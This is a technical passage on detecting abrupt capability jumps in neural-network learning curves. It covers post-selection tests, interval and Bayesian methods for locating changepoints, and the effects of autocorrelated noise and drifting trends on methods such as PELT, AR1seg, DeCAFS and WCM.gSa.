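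For a run with 1,600 checkpoints, the analyst would first evaluate every 40th one. If the jump is about $2\sigma$, it should almost always lie within four coarse gaps on either side of the resulting estimate. Evaluating the other 312 checkpoints in that range brings the total to 352, less than a quarter of the run. This works only if the first pass detects the jump, and it would miss a capability that appeared and disappeared between two coarse checkpoints. If nobody saved the checkpoints in between, the only option is to rerun the training, which would not reproduce the original run exactly.

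### Why an ordinary test is invalid

An analyst can check a reported jump by testing whether the average after it differs from the average before it, but the p-value from the usual test is correct only if the analyst chose the jump's position without looking at the data. To get the p-value, the analyst divides the difference by its standard error and finds the probability of a result at least that large if nothing changed.

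A changepoint search chooses a position because the averages on either side of it differ. With the standard penalty and 154 checkpoints, exact segmentation keeps a changepoint only if it lowers the residual sum of squares by at least $10.1\sigma^2$, which means the averages of the neighbouring segments differ by at least 3.17 standard errors. Every reported changepoint therefore has an ordinary p-value of 0.0015 or less, even if it is only noise.

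Post-selection inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with other data that would have led to the same changepoint. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2021) gives such a test for both exact and binary segmentation. The analyst chooses a window size $h$ before looking at the data, then calculates the difference between the average of the $h$ values before the changepoint and the average of the $h$ values after it. A program works out what the search would have reported if that difference had been larger or smaller, with everything else about the data unchanged. The p-value uses only the differences for which the search would still have reported a changepoint at that position.

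Suppose $\sigma=1$ and $h=10$, so the difference has a standard error of 0.447, and the search reports the changepoint only when the difference is at least 1.4 in either direction. An observed difference of 1.6 has an ordinary p-value of 0.0003. But with no jump, the difference exceeds 1.4 with a probability of only 0.0017, and a fifth of the differences that do so also exceed 1.6. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.20, which is no evidence of a jump. For an observed difference of 2.2, the corrected p-value is 0.0005, so a large jump can still be detected.

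Earlier tests for binary segmentation also held fixed the order in which the search found the changepoints and the direction of each jump. Jewell and colleagues show that these extra conditions waste information. In one of their simulated examples, the test without them confirmed five more true changes and no more false ones. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) develops the idea further.

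A simpler solution is to find the changepoint with one part of the data and test it with another. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) confirms that this is valid but finds that the search is less accurate with half the data. An analyst with saved checkpoints can use all the data for the search, then run the same models on new questions and apply an ordinary test to the new scores. This removes the effect of chance in the choice of questions, but not any random fluctuation in the models themselves.

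### Intervals and probabilities for the position

A small p-value is evidence that something changed near the reported step, but it doesn't give a range of steps where the change could have occurred. The table compares post-selection tests with other ways of expressing this uncertainty.

| Method | Question | Needs independent noise within a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-selection test | Did the mean change near this position? | Yes |
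| SMUCE | Where could each jump be? | Yes, in its original form |
| Narrowest significance pursuit | Which stretches must contain a change? | Not in the version for autoregressive data |
| Bayesian posterior | How probable is each position? | Yes, in the usual models |
| CLONE | Which interval around an estimate contains the only change? | In practice, yes |
| New seeds | How much does the step vary between runs? | No, but each run still needs a reliable date |

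*Multiscale Change-Point Inference* (Frick, Munk and Sieling, 2013) presents SMUCE, which considers all step functions whose residuals look like noise on every stretch where the function is flat, and keeps those with the fewest jumps. The confidence interval for a jump is the range of positions it takes among these functions. The analyst can limit the probability of reporting too many jumps, but the intervals are trustworthy only if the number of jumps is right, and a higher confidence level makes it easier for a function with too few jumps to pass the noise check. *Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (Fryzlewicz, 2020) cites an example with 1,500 values in which a nominal 95% confidence set had only 55% coverage. *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference* (2015) extends SMUCE to allow the noise variance to differ between segments, which is useful if the noise shrinks during training.

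Fryzlewicz's method searches for the shortest intervals in which no single level fits the data, without estimating the number of jumps. It then repeats the search to the left and right of each interval it finds. With 95% confidence, every reported interval contains at least one changepoint. The analyst can also allow a straight line or another regression model within each segment, so the curve doesn't have to be flat between jumps.

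These intervals are long because each must contain enough checkpoints to show that a change happened, as well as where. With 154 checkpoints, the threshold for 95% confidence must be at least $3.6\sigma$, or single noisy values would exceed it too often. If we ignore the noise in the averages, an interval centred on a jump of $2\sigma$ needs at least 13 checkpoints on each side. A jump of $1\sigma$ needs 52 on each side, or about two-thirds of the run in total.

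A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every position. If there is one jump between known levels and all positions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each position is proportional to $e^{-S/2\sigma^2}$, where $S$ is the residual sum of squares with the changepoint there. For the data 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 with $\sigma=1$, the middle position gets 98%. For 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, it gets only 34%, its neighbours get 21% each, and the outer two positions get 12% each, so a set with 95% probability has to include all five.

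With several jumps, the estimated precision of each location depends on how the method treats the unknown levels between jumps. Luong, Rozenholc and Nuel (2012), in *Fast estimation of posterior probabilities in change-point analysis*, hold these levels fixed at their estimates, which makes the calculation fast. They analysed 120 DNA measurements from a breast cancer cell line, using four segments. Their 95% interval for the last changepoint contained only position 96, while a method that also allowed for uncertainty in the levels gave 91 to 112. Their interval is narrower mostly because it leaves out that uncertainty.

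Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, approximate the probabilities by combining several models that each have one changepoint. They report sets about ten times smaller than those of competing methods, with the intended coverage. Their main model assumes independent normal noise, but they prove that the estimated position of a single jump remains accurate under some forms of dependence.

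*Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) drops the assumption of normal noise for series with a single change. Its method, CLONE, estimates the changepoint from every other value and uses the rest for testing. If a window around the estimate contains no change, its values should be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. CLONE tests this in smaller and smaller windows and stops when the order no longer matters. It then reports the previous window, the last one not ruled out as too narrow. The coverage guarantee holds for series of any length, but not for a learning curve with drift, because order also matters in a drifting segment. The tests may then keep rejecting exchangeability and leave a window that is much too narrow.

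All of these methods describe the uncertainty about one run. Training again with a new random seed shows how much the step varies between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that this variation can be large, using ten Pythia runs per model size. The spread of the estimated steps includes both the location error in each run and the real differences between runs. If the two are independent, then their variances add. For example, if the estimated steps have a standard deviation of 5,000 and the location error has one of 3,000, the true steps have a standard deviation of about 4,000. Runs with the same coarse checkpoints can also give the same estimate just because their jumps fall between the same two checkpoints.

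## What happens when the noise in a learning curve is correlated?

Correlated noise mostly produces false changepoints, because a run of lucky scores can look like a segment with its own level. It also makes the usual noise estimate too low, which makes the penalty too low.

Autocorrelation is the dependence between the noise at one position and the noise at later ones. Its value for neighbouring positions is ρ.

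### Where the dependence comes from

One source of correlation is the weights, which change only slightly at each training step. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) models a network as a weighted average of its training batches, with each batch's weight multiplied by a factor λ < 1 at every later step. Two checkpoints from the same run share noise from the batches that influenced both, and they become effectively independent once those batches have little influence on the later checkpoint. In a long run, this model implies a correlation of $\lambda^d$ between checkpoints $d$ steps apart. With λ = 0.999, the correlation is 0.90 at 100 steps, 0.37 at 1,000 steps and almost zero at 10,000.

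*Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023) derives a similar pattern for weights that fluctuate around the minimum of a quadratic loss. The autocorrelation of the loss decays exponentially, and more slowly in directions where the loss is flatter. A real network has many directions that differ in flatness, so a single decay rate is a simplification.

A training-loss log also contains batch noise, because each entry comes from a different batch and some batches are harder than others. If the data are well shuffled, a hard batch doesn't make the next one harder. Many programs draw examples without replacement within an epoch (one pass through the data), which makes the noise slightly anti-correlated. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that, for fixed weights, the gradient noise of two batches in the same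 epoch has a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of batches per epoch. With 1,000 batches this is about −0.001, which is too small to matter for neighbouring losses.

Smoothing the log can create strong autocorrelation. A common smoother replaces each loss with 0.9 times the previous smoothed value plus 0.1 times the new loss. Applied to independent noise, it gives ρ = 0.9 and reduces the variance to 1/19 of the original. The average of a long segment is still as uncertain as before, because smoothing adds no information. Smoothing also turns a jump into a ramp that takes 22 steps to cover 90% of the height. It is better to segment the raw log and keep the smoothed curve for plotting.

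Test scores have a different problem, because researchers usually ask the same questions at every checkpoint. *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) points out that reusing one evaluation sample makes the estimates at different checkpoints dependent. The strength of this dependence is determined by how often the answers change. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, and each answer switches between right and wrong with probability $f$ from one checkpoint to the next, independently of the others. The correlation ρ between neighbouring scores is then $1-2f$, which is 0.5 if 25% of the answers switch and 0.9 if only 5% switch.

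Questions whose answers never change are harmless because they shift every score by the same amount, which cancels when the analyst compares two checkpoints. Errors that last for several checkpoints and then change cause the damage. Drawing new questions for each checkpoint would make the sampling noise independent, but the analyst would lose the cancellation.

### Measurements from training runs

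There is some evidence that noise in the loss can be nearly independent. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) measured the autocorrelation of each training image's loss in an image classifier, recorded once per epoch for 100 epochs. After the researchers subtracted a fitted straight line from each image's curve, neighbouring residuals had a correlation of −0.025. Fitting a line produces about −0.021 even in independent noise, so almost no dependence remained. In an earlier attempt, they subtracted a five-value moving average instead and found −0.30, but this subtraction produces the same correlation in independent noise.

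Losses on single images are very noisy, however, and this noise can hide a smaller fluctuation that all images share. Batch noise can do the same in a training-loss log. Suppose slow changes in the weights contribute only 5% of the variance and follow the moving-average model with λ = 0.999, while the rest is independent batch noise. Neighbouring losses then have a correlation of just 0.05, but the variance of a long segment's average is about 100 times what it would be with independent noise, because the slow part adds up over the segment. Even when ρ is near zero, the analyst therefore has to check that small correlations at longer distances don't add up to a large total.

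*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the loss curves of repeated language-model runs. The curves differed by 0.016 on average when only the data order changed, and by 0.011 when only the initial weights changed. Runs that shared both, and had matching effective learning rates, differed by only about 0.002. Data order and initial weights evidently both affect the loss, but these averages don't show how long a deviation lasts.

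Published figures for test scores usually have the same limitation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and data orders. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise over a whole run was related to the spread of the last few scores with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The spread of a set of scores doesn't depend on their order, so it estimates σ but not ρ.

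Either quantity can change during a run. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five random seeds and separated the differences between seeds from the noise of a finite validation set. The differences between seeds were up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. Since many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, the slow noise from the weights may shrink too.

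Some score fluctuations could easily be mistaken for jumps. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that on two-answer benchmarks such as BoolQ, models usually oscillate between predicting the majority and the minority class. The developers removed such benchmarks from their evaluation suite. If the majority answer is correct 60% of the time, each switch moves the score between 60% and 40%. Adding questions would not remove this noise, because it comes from the model.

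*MaP* (2025) also distinguishes noise in the weights from noise in the measurement, and reduces the weight noise by merging several checkpoints into one model before testing it. Analysts who do this for a whole series should avoid using the same checkpoint in neighbouring merges, because the overlap would add autocorrelation, just as smoothing does.

### How the default penalty fails

The simplest model of correlated noise is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

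$$\epsilon_t = \rho\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \nu_t,$$

where the $\nu_t$ are independent. Noise terms $h$ positions apart have a correlation of $\rho^h$, and the average of a long segment of $L$ values has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\Bigl(1+2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\rho^h\Bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A changepoint search compares averages, so when the noise is correlated, the long-run variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ replaces the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$. The penalty should therefore be $2\log n$ times the long-run variance instead of $2\sigma^2\log n$.

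The usual noise estimate, which uses the differences between neighbouring values, errs in the opposite direction. Correlated neighbours are close together, so the variance of their difference is only $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the method estimates $\sigma^2$ as $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The default penalty is then too small by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

The last column of the table gives the number of independent scores whose average would be as precise as the average of 154 correlated ones.

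| ρ | Long-run variance | Difference-based estimate | Factor by which the penalty is too small | Equivalent independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | 1 | 154 |
| 0.2 | $1.5\sigma^2$ | $0.8\sigma^2$ | 1.9 | 103 |
| 0.5 | $3\sigma^2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ | 6 | 51 |
| 0.7 | $5.7\sigma^2$ | $0.3\sigma^2$ | 19 | 27 |
| 0.9 | $19\sigma^2$ | $0.1\sigma^2$ | 190 | 8 |

In a series of 154 scores with no jump, a split in the middle, chosen in advance, has about a 0.15% chance of improving the fit by more than the default penalty if the noise is independent. That chance rises to 19% with ρ = 0.5 and 80% with ρ = 0.9. Using the true $\sigma^2$ in a penalty of $2\sigma^2\log n$ lowers these two chances only to 6% and 42%.

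Autocorrelation also limits the value of extra checkpoints. Suppose scores 1,000 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation decays exponentially with distance. Scores 250 steps apart then have a correlation of 0.84. Testing every 250 steps instead of every 1,000 takes four times as many checkpoints but reduces the variance of a segment's average score by less than 4%.

### Why exact search does not help

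With correlated noise and the default penalty, the segmentation with the lowest total usually contains false changepoints, so a more thorough search only finds them more reliably.

Greedy detection can report fewer false changepoints than exact segmentation because of masking. Autocorrelated noise often wanders away from the mean and back, a pattern that binary segmentation tends to miss. In a flat series of 154 scores with ρ = 0.9, the default penalty is only a tenth of $2\sigma^2\log n$. If the noise in the middle of this series rises by $1\sigma$ for a while, and we ignore the rest of the noise, exact segmentation reports a pair of changepoints once the rise lasts three checkpoints, while binary segmentation needs 14. Neither result is acceptable, since excursions of both lengths are common at this level of autocorrelation.

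Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, recommends PELT over binary segmentation for autocorrelated data, which seems to contradict this. Li simulated ecological series of 18 values with two jumps. For jumps of $5\sigma$, binary segmentation found the right number of changepoints in 75% of series with independent noise, but in 35% with ρ = 0.6. PELT kept a detection rate of 85–91% at moderate autocorrelation.

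But Li changed the noise estimate as well as the search. Binary segmentation used a criterion that re-estimates the noise for every number of changepoints, while PELT used the standard penalty with the difference-based estimate. At ρ = 0.6 that estimate is only 40% of the true variance, which makes PELT more likely to report both real and false jumps. Every autocorrelated series in the trial contained two real jumps, so the trial couldn't measure how often PELT reports changepoints in a series that has none.

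### A larger penalty, or fewer values

The simplest remedy keeps the usual search and multiplies the penalty by the missing factor. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz tested the equivalent correction for a single changepoint on simulated series without a jump. Ignoring the autocorrelation led to many false alarms, while the corrected threshold kept the false alarm rate at or below the intended 5%. The correction was slightly too strict for ρ close to 1, because the long-run variance overstates the noise in short segments. With ρ = 0.9, the average of 20 values has about 11 times the variance it would under independent noise, compared with 19 times for a very long segment.

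They also examined how much performance suffers when the threshold is right but the cost function ignores the correlation. The simulated series had 80 values with a jump of $2\sigma$ after the twentieth. They compared the likelihood-ratio test for the true AR(1) model with the ordinary test for independent noise, and set both thresholds so that each test gave false alarms in 1% of series without a jump. The two tests detected and located the jump almost equally well until ρ reached about 0.7. Above that, the ordinary test was much worse.

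In the experiment, which assumed that ρ was known, the jump was hardest to detect with the correct test at intermediate values of ρ. When ρ is close to 1, the noise hardly changes from one value to the next, so an abrupt jump stands out. At ρ = 0.95, the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of only $0.32\sigma$, and a jump of $2\sigma$ is more than six times as large. The ordinary test doesn't benefit from this because it compares averages over long stretches.

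In practice the analyst has to estimate ρ. One way is to compare differences at two distances. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the differences between values one and two positions apart, the AR(1) model implies

$$v_1 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad v_2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho^2), \qquad \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1+\rho.$$

For $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 1.5$, this gives ρ = 0.5, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a long-run variance of 3. A jump affects only a few of the differences, so it should have little effect on robust estimates of $v_1$ and $v_2$. The result still depends on the AR(1) model. General estimates of the long-run variance avoid that assumption, but Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020) warn in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* that the most popular one tends to be too low even without changepoints, and that jumps make the problem harder.

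Another option is thinning, or keeping only every $k$th value. Under the AR(1) model, this lowers the correlation between neighbours from $\rho$ to $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.9$, keeping every tenth value lowers the correlation to 0.35 and raises the variance of a long segment's average by only 9%. The penalty still has to be about twice the standard one. Thinning is a sensible first step for a long loss log and takes little compute, and the analyst can return to the full log to locate the jump more precisely. A series of 154 checkpoints would shrink to 15, too few to detect anything but large, lasting jumps.

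### AR1seg and DeCAFS

AR1seg instead removes the correlation before the search. It estimates ρ, replaces each value with $z_t = y_t - \rho y_{t-1}$, and runs an ordinary exact search. Within a segment, the noise in the new series is $\nu_t$, which is independent.

The transformation distorts the first value after a jump. With ρ = 0.5, the series 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 becomes 0, 0, 4, 2, 2 from the second value on. The new segment's level is 2, but its first value is 4 because the method subtracted half of the old level instead of half of the new one. The search may therefore report two consecutive changepoints where there is only one, and AR1seg needs an extra step to delete the spurious one.

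*A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (Chakar, 2019) extends the method to noise that depends on several earlier values. The extended method estimates this dependence from differences between values, treating jumps as outliers, and deletes changepoints that follow another too closely. Chakar proves that, in long series, the estimated positions are as accurate, up to a constant factor, as those from standard methods with independent noise. The simulated series had 7,200 or 14,400 values, a length that a loss log can easily reach but a checkpoint series can't.

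DeCAFS, which Romano and colleagues introduced, handles the first value correctly. It also allows the mean to wander between jumps:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t + \delta_t.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a small random step with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and $\delta_t$ is zero except immediately after a changepoint. The noise around this mean is AR(1). Apart from a term for the first value, DeCAFS minimises

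$$\sum_{t=2}^{n}\left[\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}-\delta_t)^2}{\sigma_\eta^2}+\frac{\bigl((y_t-\mu_t)-\rho(y_{t-1}-\mu_{t-1})\bigr)^2}{\sigma_\nu^2}\right]+\beta m,$$

where $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of $\nu_t$ and $m$ is the number of changepoints. A step in the mean therefore costs either an amount that grows with its square or a flat $\beta$, whichever is lower. The algorithm reports a changepoint wherever the flat charge is lower.

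PELT can't minimise this total because the cost of a segment depends on the level just before it. DeCAFS stores the lowest total so far as a function of the current mean, much as FPOP does, and updates the function with each new value. The search is exact and takes a fraction of a second for the roughly 4,000 bore-hole measurements. On these data, a standard cost with a larger penalty still gave too many changepoints, while the DeCAFS segmentation looked much more reasonable.

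Romano and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated series with AR(1) noise and a constant mean between jumps. FPOP with a larger penalty did surprisingly well until ρ exceeded about 0.5. At high autocorrelation, DeCAFS was the most accurate method on series with jumps, while AR1seg lost power, probably because its approximation is inaccurate for the first value after a jump, which is the most informative when the noise changes slowly. On series without jumps, AR1seg did better because its default penalty rarely allowed a false changepoint.

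The theory behind DeCAFS suggests that dense checkpoints could help locate a jump even when they do little to help detect it. The theory covers a fixed period with more and more measurements, so that neighbouring noise terms become ever more similar. DeCAFS then finds the exact position of every jump with probability approaching 1. This result requires the mean to jump between two neighbouring measurements, however close together they are. If a capability takes 500 steps to appear, checkpoints every ten steps will show a steep climb instead. Independent measurement noise, such as noise from using new test questions at each checkpoint, would also remove the advantage.

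### Jumps and strong autocorrelation look alike

All of these remedies need an estimate of the autocorrelation, and that estimate depends on which changes in level the analyst considers real. Take the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, which has one jump and no noise. An analyst who assumes there is no jump measures deviations from the overall mean of 1.5 and finds an autocorrelation of 0.5. For 154 values with a noise-free jump in the middle, the same calculation gives 0.98.

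It is just as easy to underestimate the correlation by fitting jumps that aren't there. Suppose a series has ρ = 0.9 and no jumps, and the analyst divides it into segments of ten values. Subtracting each segment's average removes most of the slow fluctuation, leaving residuals with an apparent correlation of only about 0.5. A search that places changepoints where they best fit the noise would probably reduce the apparent correlation further. The analyst could then wrongly conclude from the residuals that the noise is only moderately correlated and that the changepoints are real.

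Grantham and colleagues call this the conflation of "extra changepoints" with "larger autocorrelation", and their example is the apparent late surge in global warming. A longer series makes the two easier to distinguish because noise with ρ = 0.9 returns to its mean many times, while a real change in level lasts. A short series may contain only one or two excursions to judge by.

DeCAFS similarly has difficulty telling apart its two kinds of slow movement, random-walk drift and AR(1) noise. Under AR(1) noise with ρ = 0.9 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of the difference between two values is 0.20 at distance one, 0.38 at distance two and 0.54 at distance three. A pure random walk with a variance of 0.19 per step gives 0.19, 0.38 and 0.57. The two models differ clearly only at longer distances, where a short series has few independent comparisons. When Romano and colleagues simulated a slow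 sine wave with independent noise and no jumps, DeCAFS wrongly fitted the wave as autocorrelation in about half of the series, which led to more false changepoints.

Raw scores are even less informative about the noise. The *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), a contest to design evaluations for early language-model training, rewards benchmarks whose scores are strongly autocorrelated, because this is a sign of smooth progress. A steadily rising curve has high autocorrelation even without noise. To measure ρ, the analyst first has to subtract the learning curve, but its shape is what they are trying to find.

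Cho and Fryzlewicz designed WCM.gSa to reduce this problem by starting with too many changepoints instead of too few. It combines wild contrast maximisation, a greedy-type search, with a selection rule called the gappy Schwarz algorithm.

1. The search is a variant of wild binary segmentation that keeps splitting without a threshold and then ranks all the splits by their CUSUM statistics.
2. Real jumps should have much larger statistics than correlated noise in a long series. The method looks for large gaps in the ranking and uses them to form a short list of candidate sets, each containing the previous one.
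3. Starting with the largest set, it fits an autoregression together with the changepoints. It then checks whether the changepoints that the next smaller set leaves out improve Schwarz's criterion enough. If they don't, it moves on to the smaller set.

The third step compares a model with these changepoints to one without them, using the autoregression estimated with the changepoints included for both. Cho and Fryzlewicz found that if the autoregression is estimated separately for each model, the one without jumps fits the shifts as correlated noise and is often chosen, even when the series contains several real jumps.

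WCM.gSa needs no separate estimate of the long-run variance, but its guarantees assume that every segment occupies a fixed share of a long series. In one trial, on series of 2,000 values with AR(1) noise at ρ = 0.9 and no jumps, WCM.gSa reported almost no false changepoints, while DeCAFS reported at least one in more than half of the series. DeCAFS's noise model was correct for these series, so the false changepoints probably came from errors in its parameter estimates. In another trial, with negatively correlated noise and five jumps in 1,000 values, WCM.gSa found the right number of jumps in all 1,000 series and DeCAFS found it in 742. The comparison comes from WCM.gSa's inventors, and the series were much longer than a typical set of checkpoints.

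Several training runs of the same configuration provide evidence about noise correlation that a single short series can't. An analyst can subtract the average curve from each run and correlate what remains at neighbouring checkpoints. The curve doesn't have to be flat or free of jumps, but if the runs jump at different steps, the differences in timing will look like strong autocorrelation.

Some studies avoid the problem by treating each run as one observation. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) calculates a correlation within each run and then counts the runs in which it is positive. If it is positive in all 90 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of positive runs starts at 96%. Treating the checkpoints within those runs as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) acknowledges that nearby checkpoints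 share history, which weakens its main comparison because it uses ten checkpoints from one run.

Separate runs can still share fluctuations that come from the test. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), the learning curves for a given test example had similar peaks and dips in different runs. A typical example's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves for 99.93% of other examples. A bump that recurs in every run may therefore come from a few questions. The analyst can check this by testing the same checkpoints on different questions.

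### Live detection

Telling jumps from correlated noise is even harder for online methods. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues developed AR(p)-focus for this situation in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026). The method estimates an autoregression from an initial stretch without changes, which they call the probationary period. It then computes a likelihood-ratio statistic after each new value and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold.

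They compared AR(p)-focus with a detector that assumes independent noise, setting the thresholds so that both gave false alarms in 5% of simulated series of 10,000 values. When AR(p)-focus was given the true autoregression, the two detected changes about equally fast under weak correlation, and its advantage grew as the correlation got stronger. But when it had to estimate the autoregression from a short probationary period and the correlation was strong, its estimates were so poor that it was slower than the detector that ignored the correlation. Assuming that the noise depends on too many earlier values did little harm, but assuming too few did more.

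Their way of setting the threshold is also useful for finished runs. They simulate many series without changes from the estimated noise model, repeat the whole procedure on each, including estimating the autoregression, and choose the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. An analyst can choose the penalty for an exact search in the same way. The threshold then allows for some of the uncertainty in ρ, provided the stretch used to estimate ρ contains no jumps.

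Fan and colleagues also applied the detectors to three records of telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 measurements. On the first, AR(p)-focus flagged 4,030 changepoints and the detector for independent noise flagged 889. For changes that both found, the average delay was 1.9 measurements with AR(p)-focus and 29.3 with the independent-noise detector. The true changes are unknown, so the higher count could include false alarms if the estimated noise model was wrong.

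The probationary period in this application was 1,000 measurements, and some of the simulations used 4,000. A training-loss log reaches that length early in a run, but a series of 154 test scores is too short. A team monitoring test scores would therefore have to estimate the autocorrelation from earlier runs and assume that the new run behaves the same way.

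## What happens when the curve drifts instead of staying flat?

A search restricted to flat segments reports jumps in a smooth curve even when the noise is independent. Suppose a ramp of 100 values rises by $0.04\sigma$ per value, or about $4\sigma$ in all. The standard penalty is $2\sigma^2\log 100$, or about $9.2\sigma^2$. The table gives the total for equal segments, in units of $\sigma^2$, ignoring the noise so that only the shape matters.

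| Flat segments | Residual sum of squares | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133.3 | 0 | 133.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 27.6 | 36.0 |

Exact segmentation reports three segments. Binary segmentation reports four, because it splits the ramp in the middle and then splits each half, since each of those splits saves 12.5. The ramp has no true jumps, so exact segmentation reports two false jumps and binary segmentation reports three. The exact answer also has the lower total.

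For a ramp of $n$ values that rises by $R$, the best number of segments is roughly

$$k = \left(\frac{nR^2}{6\beta}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose a test score climbs steadily by 50 percentage points over 154 checkpoints, with noise of 1.58 points. The formula gives 14 segments, or 13 false jumps. With four times as many checkpoints, it gives 20 segments. Denser checkpoints eventually overcome masking, but they also produce more false jumps.

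A larger penalty is a poor remedy because it also hides smaller real jumps. To remove every changepoint from the 100-value ramp, $\beta$ would have to be about $100\sigma^2$. A real jump with ten values on either side would then have to exceed $4.5\sigma$ to be detectable, instead of $1.4\sigma$. DeCAFS allows for drift, but only as a random walk, which has no tendency to keep moving in one direction.

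*Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) shows the same error in real measurements of a rotating bacterium. The bacterium alternates between standing still and turning at a roughly constant speed. A model with flat segments represents each turn as a series of short rests, which makes no physical sense.

### Power laws and the choice of axis

Training loss usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly, often roughly as a power of the training step. Suppose the loss is $3t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ counts thousands of steps, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.8. Where the curve falls by $s$ per checkpoint, the best flat segment is about $(6\beta/s^2)^{1/3}$ checkpoints long, where $\beta$ is the penalty per changepoint. That is between three and four checkpoints around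 step 10,000 and about 19 around step 100,000. The false jumps are therefore closest together early in the run, where a reader would expect real ones.

Plotting the loss against the logarithm of the step doesn't change this result, because a flat-segment search uses only the order of the values, not the spacing between steps. The spacing matters when segments can slope. On a linear axis, this curve's steepness falls from 0.3 per thousand steps to 0.0013, so a method that fits straight lines needs several of them. With both loss and step on logarithmic scales, the curve is a single straight line with a slope of −0.1.

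Many loss curves approach a floor above zero, and taking logarithms doesn't straighten them. For $1.5 + 1.5t^{-0.3}$, with $t$ in thousands of steps, the slope on logarithmic scales goes from −0.15 at step 1,000 to −0.06 at step 100,000, although nothing abrupt happens. Subtracting the floor before taking logarithms would straighten the curve, but the analyst has to estimate the floor, and a wrong estimate introduces a bend.

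Fitting the curve on both a linear and a logarithmic axis helps separate kinks from curvature. If the slope abruptly doubles at step 30,000 on the linear axis, it also doubles there on the logarithmic axis, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes on both sides by the same factor. Kinks that a method adds only to follow a smooth bend tend to move or disappear when the axis changes.

### Subtracting a fitted trend

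One remedy is to subtract a smooth trend and search the residuals for jumps. This works well if the trend comes from outside the series, such as from theory or other runs, but a trend fitted to the series itself absorbs part of any jump.

If a noise-free series has one jump of size $\Delta$ in the middle, the best straight line through it rises by $1.5\Delta$ from end to end. Subtracting this line leaves residuals that slope downwards, jump by $\Delta$, and slope downwards again. The averages of the two halves then differ by only $\Delta/4$, so a split at the jump reduces the squared error by a sixteenth as much as it did before the subtraction. The downward slopes can also produce false jumps.

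It is safer to fit the trend and the changepoints together. Grantham and colleagues do this with a model that can include linear or quadratic trends, seasonal patterns and autocorrelated noise. A simpler option is to fit a separate straight line to each segment. The cost of a segment then depends only on the data in that segment, so optimal partitioning and PELT work as before. Each changepoint adds a position, a level and a slope, so the SIC penalty is $3\sigma^2\log n$.

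The extra flexibility makes jumps harder to detect, because a single sloping line already follows part of a jump. In a series of 154 checkpoints, a jump between two ten-checkpoint segments has to exceed about $3.5\sigma$, compared with $1.4\sigma$ for flat segments. On the 1,000-question test, that is 5.5 points instead of 2.2. An analyst with good reason to think a metric is flat between jumps should therefore keep the flat model.

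### Taking differences

Another common remedy is to replace the series with the differences between neighbouring values, $d_t = y_{t+1}-y_t$. A steady rise then becomes a constant level, and a change of slope becomes a jump in the mean, which PELT can look for.

Differencing adds dependence to the noise, however. If the original noise is independent, each difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, and neighbouring differences have a correlation of −0.5 because they share a value with opposite signs. When an analyst averages the differences over a segment, all the values in between cancel out:

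$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} d_t = \frac{y_{L+1}-y_1}{L}.$$

The average difference therefore depends only on the first and last values. Over 51 checkpoints, it estimates the slope with a standard error of $0.028\sigma$, compared with $0.0095\sigma$ for a straight line fitted to all 51 values. A standard search also treats the differences as independent, which implies a standard error of $0.2\sigma$, about seven times the true $0.028\sigma$, and makes the penalty far too high for long segments.

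Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, illustrate the loss from differencing with a simulated series whose slope changes several times. The changes are easy to see in the original values but almost impossible to see in the differences, and PELT locates them poorly.

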